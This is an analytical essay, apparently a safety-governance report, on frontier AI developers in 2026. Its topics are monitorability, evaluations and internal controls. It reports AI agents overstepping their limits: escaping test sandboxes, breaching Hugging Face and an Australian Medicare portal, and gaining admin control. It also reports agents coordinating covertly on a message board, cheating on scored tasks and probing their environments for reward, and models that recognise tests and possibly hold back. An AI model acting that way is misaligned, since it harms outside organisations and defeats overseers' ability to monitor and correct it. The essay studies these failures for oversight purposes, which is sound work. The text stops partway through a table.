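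The cause is disputed. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that part of Astra used a technique that passes data through the same block of the network several times before the model writes anything. Kahn cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But the repeated passes are a form of reasoning that leaves no readable text. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to the design. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

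Even critics who accepted that Astra's reasoning was still readable worried that rivals might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. This would be a clear case of normalisation, with each company citing the last one's limited use to justify its own slightly broader use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. So far, though, the worry about rivals is a prediction, and OpenAI measured and published the loss in readability before anyone outside the company could have found it.

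In its defence, OpenAI says Astra is also better behaved than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

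If those results hold in ordinary use, Astra may need less watching. But its reasoning is harder to read, so a fall in flags is weaker evidence that it misbehaves less. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 of those cases, while the newer model gets 40 flags. If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, the newer model misbehaved 50 times. If it now catches only 40%, the newer model misbehaved 100 times, as often as the older one. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's monitor lost that much accuracy, and monitors can also use a model's actions.

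OpenAI promised that any further loss of monitorability would stay within a certain limit unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that this model was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Outsiders could tell how close this further loss came to the limit only if the limit were published in the same units as the test results.

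### Models that outgrow their tests

Developers could long justify releasing a model simply by arguing that it could not do anything very dangerous. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained why that argument would soon fail. Once models do well on tests of dangerous knowledge, a developer has to show instead that its safeguards would prevent harm, and tests of safeguards were much less mature at the time.

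A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few for it to fail.

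In June, METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat on tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden information about the expected answer. METR's estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it detected and treated such attempts (METR, 2026). By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

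Harder tasks would help with the first problem and stricter rules with the second. The remedy is less clear if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Its biology results were also inconsistent, according to thezvi. OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline, one outside evaluator found large improvements, and another found mixed results. thezvi suspects the model of holding back, but the tests may have measured different skills.

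Wider tests also bring more uncertainty. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a single model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about behaviour outside the settings the testers chose.

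This matters because safety frameworks tie safeguards to measured capabilities. For example, Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's plan to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all its internal AI development by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR later estimated a speedup close to that threshold, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times that extended well above and below it.

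A developer can respond to that uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards early, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. This keeps the safety margin even when tests can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer instead waits for proof, then the less precise its tests become, the longer it can run a dangerous model with weak protection.

### Safeguards that grew

Limits on access to hacking capabilities are the clearest case of a safeguard tightening as models improved. Astra was the first model to reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI restricted the most dangerous of these capabilities to a small group of vetted users. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer the version with fewer cyber refusals only to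 a smaller, separately approved group. Each customer it turns away is a possible lost sale, so these restrictions are evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins.

Protection against biological misuse also grew. In April 2025, while the press was reporting shorter tests, OpenAI added a monitor to o3 and o4-mini for requests related to biological and chemical threats. By November 2026 the company had begun to prepare for models at the Critical level in biology, although it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached only the level below. It was working through four detailed scenarios to decide what safeguards it would need. A developer that wants its margin to keep pace with capability should plan for a threshold before crossing it.

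Astra also became much better at resisting hidden instructions in the documents and web pages it reads. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of these attacks it resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one eighteenth as many got through. But if customers gave their agents 18 times as many untrusted documents to read, about as many attacks would get through as before, and each might do more damage because the agents could do more. Progress can also reverse, as when OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were worse at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety rules and adjusted how they handled high-risk requests.

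OpenAI also added controls inside the company, where restrictions on customers do not affect a model's behaviour. It isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted the stored model, and monitored all work in which the model used software tools, alerting staff who could stop it. It suspended work that did not yet meet these standards and delayed some of its larger training runs while it set stricter requirements for them. When it released Astra, it extended the monitoring to customers' use of tools, which it said took significant computing power.

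Some of these measures reduced existing safety debt, since OpenAI wrote that the first of them addressed weaknesses exposed by the Hugging Face incident. The measures are real improvements, but OpenAI used them to support the release of a more dangerous model, so risk compensation may have offset some or all of the gain. The extra monitoring also relies partly on reading the chain of thought, which had become less informative in the same model.

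### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether a system card came out on time, and independent researchers can test how well a public model resists attack. But outsiders cannot verify how long staff tested the model or whether a safety team had the power to delay its release. They also have to rely on OpenAI's own statements that its automated graders ignore written reasoning and that its internal monitors catch as much as the company reports.

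A few outsiders have seen more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some unpublished information in the first half of the year. An inspection like this can establish what a safety margin was at one time. METR or someone else would have to repeat the same measurements on later models and publish the results to show whether the margin is shrinking.

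Public reports can omit important evidence. METR's later report on Anthropic was an unusually close look at how fast capability was growing, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

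## The incidents of 2026: who was warned, who was told and what changed

After a serious incident, a company has to explain decisions it would normally keep private. Frontier developers had many such decisions to explain in 2026. Their accounts, and those of investigators and employees, help show who the danger had been hidden from and whether the companies fixed the causes of near misses or came to tolerate them.

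### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They were taking a hacking test in an environment OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of software. By 19 July, agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents could read 956 of the secrets stored there.

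OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data. The company called it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last such warning. The attack was a near miss, because agents with that much access to another company's systems could have done far more harm.

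OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, partly for a sound reason. It switched off the filter that blocks hacking because it wanted to know the most its models could do, and the filter would have made them look less capable. It also gave the agents brief, general instructions instead of its product instructions, which tell a model to stay within bounds, and left out the second model that checks risky actions in advance. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure, and that the checking model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

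OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning, and the need to measure capability does not explain why, since monitoring a model need not change its score. The company had suitable tools by about that time. IT Brief UK describes one of them, a session-wide monitor that OpenAI had built for its long-running internal model.

OpenAI attributes the gap in its monitoring to its view of where the risk was greatest. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, says monitoring had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which the company considered the riskiest work. The technical report, from eight days later, says the focus was internal coding rather than research. The two accounts don't quite match, but in both the hacking test was outside the focus of monitoring.

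OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had closely studied that kind of behaviour by the time it made it. Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so leaving it out had saved money, though OpenAI does not give cost as a reason for doing so.

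### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

Agents had been bypassing their limits for two months. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, although the company had not given them a way to communicate. Some also reached the internet. An internal team saw examples of both in late May. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in the hacking test that were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

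A week later the service crashed. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline, cut off the agents' access and blocked the route they had used. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. No alert led OpenAI to these agents until 19 July.

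Two groups inside the company, the team in May and the responders in June, had noticed the message board before the leaders handling the July response understood it. Barkett and colleagues' idea of structural secrecy fits this sequence much better than it fits the resignations they cite. The repair also shows how people can misread a near miss. OpenAI treated the events of early July as a fault in one piece of software and fixed it. Someone who thought the events showed agents persistently looking for a way out would have expected the agents to find another way.

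When OpenAI staff reviewed the reasoning that models had written during training, they also found that the models had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, particularly when the tools for a task were missing or broken. Some had earned rewards for it. Nobody seems to have concealed this behavior, but the company had not looked for it, so the people running the training did not know they were encouraging it.

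Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues to how the test would score them. They could already produce correct answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring system would reject answers obtained that way. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never included that check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

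The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A bigger limitation was that the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. It therefore gives independent evidence of what the agents did but almost none of why staff let the testing continue, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI and its employees for that explanation.

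### The emails about monitoring

According to The New York Times, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the agents escaped, saying the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra precautions followed. The report, which DT Next republished, draws on messages the newspaper had seen and on workers who spoke anonymously.

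Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it also recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He did not dispute the exchange in his quoted reply. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's own reports confirm the central point, that its monitoring did not cover the test.

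Some outside researchers described a similar reception. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but the foundation's researcher said the report had languished until he contacted friends at the company. Neither case involved escaping agents, but they suggest that slow responses to warnings also occurred outside testing.

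As reported, the emails show that executives heard about a gap and put the schedule first, which seems to support the incentive view. But they do not show whether the executives knowingly accepted the danger or sincerely misjudged it, because their answer would have been the same in either case.

Different people also seem to have held two important pieces of information. Executives had heard that monitoring was thin, while an internal team had seen agents get round their restrictions. Either fact is less worrying alone, because thin monitoring matters less if models behave well, and a misbehaving agent matters less if somebody is watching it. There is no sign that anyone who could have stopped the tests connected the two. Most plausibly, pressure to release models determined how much monitoring OpenAI did, and the divisions between its teams then kept it from noticing that this was too little.

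Hindsight may make the executives look worse than they were. A company of OpenAI's size presumably receives many internal warnings, and reporters are most likely to hear about the ones that came true. If executives had received emails about 50 different gaps, they might have had no good way to pick out this one. But the employees were asking for a basic precaution, and the case for it did not depend on predicting a particular accident.

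The cost of the investigation would not necessarily have changed a purely financial decision about how much to monitor. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that the computing power for the investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the work it covers, the same money would have paid for monitoring work that cost $20 million to $75 million, probably a small part of OpenAI's annual spending on training and testing. The delays to its research may well have cost more. Hugging Face had to bear its own losses unless OpenAI compensated it, so OpenAI's costs did not reflect all of the risk when it decided how much to monitor.

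### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent got into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. When the portal repeatedly blocked its requests for some information, the agent found a way round the blocks to both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor".

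The delay in reporting the breach was harder to excuse. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. The dates are striking when compared with those of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Step | Medicare portal (Australian dates) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 19 June | 11–13 July |
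| OpenAI identified its agents' involvement | By 12 August | 20 July |
| OpenAI told the victim | 10 September | 20 July |
| The public heard of the breach | 24 September | 16 July |
| The public heard of OpenAI's involvement | 24 September | 21 July |

For nearly eight weeks, nobody seems to have known about the Medicare breach. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not noticed it, and OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of test and training runs. The agency did not learn of the breach until four weeks after OpenAI did. In that time, it could not repair the weakness that the agent had used, and somebody else might have found it.

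The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the US date of the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch".

The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

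On 16 September, OpenAI published a policy for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six examples, which did not include the Medicare breach. The policy puts cases that affect outsiders on a slower track, partly for security. Giving a victim time to repair a weakness is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had by then already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found traces that pointed to OpenAI. Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach. The incentive view predicts this difference, because a company has more reason to disclose a breach quickly if the victim is likely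 to trace it anyway. But two cases are too few to establish that view, and the Medicare breach was also less serious and was found during a very large review.

OpenAI's review found many more cases. On 25 September, the company disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI did not consider any of these interactions breaches. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

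### Anthropic's breaches and the tens of thousands of incidents

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The tests dated back to April. In one case, code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

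Setting up a test incorrectly is different from deciding to do without a safeguard. But if the earliest breach happened in April, it took about three months to become public, so either nobody was watching closely enough to catch it or Anthropic knew and waited. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records or to speak up, although Anthropic may already have been investigating.

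Google and Meta have also said that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took only two of them, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the rest, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It is therefore hard to blame the escapes on one company's carelessness, even if OpenAI had the largest known number of them.

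In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that independent evaluators would consider a problem. Examples in the Free Press Journal's account of the report range from bypassing a safeguard to hijacking a website. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

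The total is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released in September, tried to escape in 1.5% of the runs in one set of tests. Anthropic stressed that these tests were adversarial and that the model could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 escape attempts, and 20,000 attempts would require more than 1.3 million runs. The rate is unlikely to be the same in ordinary work, where a model can usually finish its task without breaking a rule.

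OpenAI's review suggests a much lower rate overall. If the company accounted for 50,000 incidents and had reviewed two billion runs, that would be one incident in every 40,000 runs. Even a rate that low can matter at this scale. If "more than 100 organisations" means about 100, and all the cases came from those two billion runs, OpenAI notified an outside organisation about one run in 20 million, but about 100 organisations still had an uninvited agent in their systems or on their websites.

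The published figures do not give the share of incidents that came from deliberately adversarial tests. An escape attempt in such a test is partly a success for the testers, who set out to provoke it and could prepare for it. The Medicare breach is more worrying because the agent was doing ordinary research and OpenAI did not notice for weeks. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident, or 700 if each agent counts separately. The report is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but the incident count does not measure how close any of the incidents came to serious harm.

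### Pauses, restarts and a shelved model

OpenAI responded more strongly after each major incident. In early July, it repaired one service and restarted its test after two days. After it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it stopped the test altogether, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the internal model most responsible. It also paused research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume.

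On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In a later post, *Path to Astra*, it said that this run had restarted on 28 August. The pause was a response both to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability.

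Anthropic at first took a different position, saying in mid-August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises its tasks) for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because a company can pause its riskier training while continuing the rest. Outsiders cannot tell which company gave up more without knowing how much work each one delayed.

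OpenAI's tighter controls soon failed. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, but a review found other cases of unauthorised access that the company had missed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, 2026).

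OpenAI had apparently become better at catching escapes since July, although its attempt to prevent one had failed again and some cases still went undetected. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them, and by then they had broken into another company. In September, the known access was limited and OpenAI stopped the training run.

Training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The main new condition was that the models could no longer reach the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and testing into offline environments.

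Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and the company repaired the weaknesses they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route. Still, OpenAI was now deliberately looking for escapes, which it had not done thoroughly enough in July.

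Outsiders learned about the September pause within days, but OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review the day before. Earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but they had not verified the repairs.

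OpenAI did more about each new escape, at considerable cost. This is good evidence of correction, because a company that was learning to tolerate escapes would probably have done less as they became familiar. But OpenAI underestimated the problem twice. Agents got past its early July fixes within a day or so, and the controls it announced in August failed within about five weeks. OpenAI had not shown that it could keep such failures small, which iterative deployment requires.

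The strongest sign of correction was OpenAI's decision on 28 September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful. This time it put the researchers' concerns ahead of the release schedule, which had come first in the emails about monitoring.

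By then, however, the incentives had also changed. Governments and customers were watching OpenAI closely, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so another public failure would have been unusually damaging. It is hard to know what the company would have done under less scrutiny. Holding back one version also did not solve the underlying problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was harder to monitor than its predecessor in some tests.

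### What employees said in November

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers could find a way to control the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives no longer understood how serious the dangers were.

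Many people at both companies gave similar accounts, which makes this stronger evidence than the two employees' emails in one respect. But the emails named a specific gap that OpenAI later confirmed, whereas outsiders cannot test a general judgement about unreleased models. The sources were also not a random sample, since worried staff have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, they were describing risks that the public could not see and that executives, in their view, did not fully appreciate. If they were right, the disclosures of the previous months had revealed particular incidents but not how large the current safety margin was.

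OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even when that was costly, and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Two of the year's incidents involved internal models: the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release, and the agent that got into the Medicare portal. When a model stays internal, independent researchers and customers have no chance to find its faults.

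## Internal controls and how they hold under pressure

An internal control is a rule or arrangement that a company uses to limit its own decisions. It is easy to follow until doing so would delay a valuable product or stop an expensive training run. Few controls at AI developers have a public record of being tested in this way.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
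| Stopping training or holding back a model | Schedule pressure outweighs a warning | Changed decisions at OpenAI in 2026, mostly after incidents |
| Safety evidence before training continues | A model does harm before anyone releases it | Held up OpenAI's largest training run in August 2026 |
| A board that can overrule executives | Executives gain from risks that others bear | OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he was back within days |
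| Internal reporting channels | Bad news does not reach the top | In use at developers, but a warning reached OpenAI's executives and changed nothing |
| Internal audit | Directors hear only the executives' account | Other industries |
| Written dissent | Leaders overrule an objection without answering it | Other industries |
| Pay tied to safety | Staff earn more by taking risks | Other industries, with mixed results |
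| Safety staff whom product managers cannot overrule | The people who want to ship also judge the danger | Only proposed for AI developers |
| Pre-mortems | A clean record makes failure hard to imagine | Only proposed for AI developers |
| Safety-debt register | Temporary gaps become permanent | Only proposed for AI developers |

### Who can stop a release

In 1986, NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff at AI developers to report outside the product line and to be able to delay or stop a release without product managers overruling them. They would also require evidence of safety before each step from a small release to a larger one.

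OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of this. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The company's leaders appoint the group's members to renewable one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

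One reason to leave the decision with a single accountable person is that a safety official with a veto might block too much, since the official would take much of the blame for a disaster but lose little from a needless delay. A company could limit that problem by letting the official impose a delay of, say, two weeks, which only the board could shorten or extend.

OpenAI's leaders released the GPT-4o update despite expert testers' misgivings, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. There is no sign that the researchers had more formal power than the testers, so the second decision may owe more to the scrutiny OpenAI was under by then than to its internal controls.

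A stopping rule set in advance depends less on who is in charge that day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack. Software checks a model's internal activity as the model writes and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

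The new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. On 27 June, the staff on call saw suspicious activity in the hacking test and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the activity was harmless.

By November, OpenAI had a central control that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on each project to build its own off switch. But the alert and the decision to stop the model could still take an hour in total, about as long as OpenAI's long-running internal model once needed to find a way to publish a result outside the company.

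False alarms will put this rule under pressure. If OpenAI monitored 20,000 runs a day and one in 1,000 harmless runs set off a serious alert, staff would have about 20 false alarms to clear every day. If they cleared only nine in ten of them in time, they would pause about two harmless runs a day. Researchers would soon complain, and staff could start clearing alerts too easily. The company could check for this by having someone else re-examine a sample of the cleared alerts. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many alerts its staff clear or how many pauses follow.

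Drills could also show whether people respond properly. OpenAI planned regular safety drills in 2023, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI gave them lower priority in its 2025 framework, preferring to attack and assess its safeguards continuously. Such testing is a good way to find weak software, but in June 2026 the security tool worked and people misjudged what it had found. A drill might not have changed their advice, but it would have let them practise making that decision.

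### Whether safety needs its own department

Elon Musk has defended the opposite approach for xAI, his AI company. He argues that safety is every engineer's job and that a separate safety department is for show. Such a department can be powerless and still reassure outsiders. Engineers may also check their own work less carefully if they think somebody else is responsible for safety.

Sharing the job among everyone can cause the same problem, though. If ten engineers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a fault, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will. If each looks less carefully because they rely on the other nine, and their individual chance falls to 5%, the group's chance falls to 40%.

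Engineers also need the power to act on what they notice. Toyota made quality every worker's job partly by letting any of them stop the production line. Morton Thiokol's engineers noticed the danger to Challenger and argued against the launch, but their managers could withdraw the objection. Musk's approach would be much more convincing if any engineer at an AI company could halt a training run without risking their career.

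The widely used three lines model combines shared responsibility with independent checks. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI. The people who build and sell the products form the first line and have ultimate responsibility for managing the risk. Specialists in risk, security or compliance form the second line, which helps and challenges the product teams. Internal auditors form the third line. They examine whether the safety measures work and report to the board, but do not run the measures themselves.

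Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a board needs internal auditors because most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If a chief risk officer reports that the company's tests found little danger, the chief auditor might tell the directors that the tests were badly designed. Auditors can find such flaws by reading documents, interviewing staff and sitting in on meetings. They can also use early test results to predict later ones, which gives some idea of how far the results apply beyond the original test.

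OpenAI had monitoring tools at the time of the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but mostly used them elsewhere. An auditor who compared a list of risky tests with a list of monitored ones could have found the gap without predicting what the agents would do. The board could then have asked why the gap existed, even if the executives hadn't thought it worth mentioning.

The evidence from other industries that internal audit works is encouraging but not very strong. Schuett cites studies that associate it with better internal controls, less fraud and higher financial performance. Well-run companies may be more likely to invest in auditors, which would explain some of the association. The three lines model is especially popular in finance, yet large banks already had internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis.

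Schuett acknowledges that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they need enough skill to recognise a bad practice. In 2022, he described AI-specific internal auditing as a profession in its infancy. A large technology company could add AI specialists to its existing audit team, but a typical research lab would have to create a team.

More checking can also leave directors less well informed. If the safety group, the compliance staff and several outside testers send separate reports, directors may get tired of reading them, and each group may assume that another has run a particular test. Schuett therefore wants internal auditors to coordinate the work. When he wrote, public evidence suggested that no frontier developer had an internal audit function of this kind. The section on responsibility for risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026)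 describes legal and compliance reviews, which belong to the second line.

### Objections that need an answer

In the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing cases, people inside the organisation raised concerns through the proper channels, and others followed procedure in overruling them. Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company should record safety objections, answer them in writing and send them up a reporting line separate from the managers under pressure to release.

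NASA adopted a formal process for dissent after losing the shuttle Columbia, and the process was soon tested. In 2006, the agency's chief engineer and chief safety officer recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch anyway. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. The two officials still objected to risking the shuttle but accepted that the crew had a refuge. The flight returned safely.

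The safe return is weak evidence of who was right. But NASA had recorded the disagreement, and Griffin had given a reason that others could check. He based it on what would happen if foam struck, rather than on earlier safe returns.

When employees warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly, which did not address the danger. A stricter procedure would have required them to state how they expected to notice an escaping agent, or who had accepted the risk of not noticing one. They could still have gone ahead, but it would have been harder to do so without learning what other staff had already seen.

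Written objections only help if somebody has an objection, and a pre-mortem is a way to help people think of some. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has already failed badly, and each person writes down how that could have happened. For the hacking test, the team would have asked how agents from the test came to break into another company. Someone might have written that the filters were off, that nobody was watching, and that agents in training had already reached the internet.

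Barkett and colleagues favor pre-mortems because they reveal how much risk people are silently accepting. The exercise takes little effort, which is also its weakness. A team can list several plausible disasters and then change nothing, so each serious item needs an owner and a deadline.

### A register of known gaps

The safety-debt register that Wallich and Douglas propose could record an owner and a deadline for each known gap. The two cards below illustrate this with invented figures for a chatbot that later gains the ability to run software. In both cases, the same monitor checks one session in ten, overnight.

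| Field on the card | As a chatbot | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
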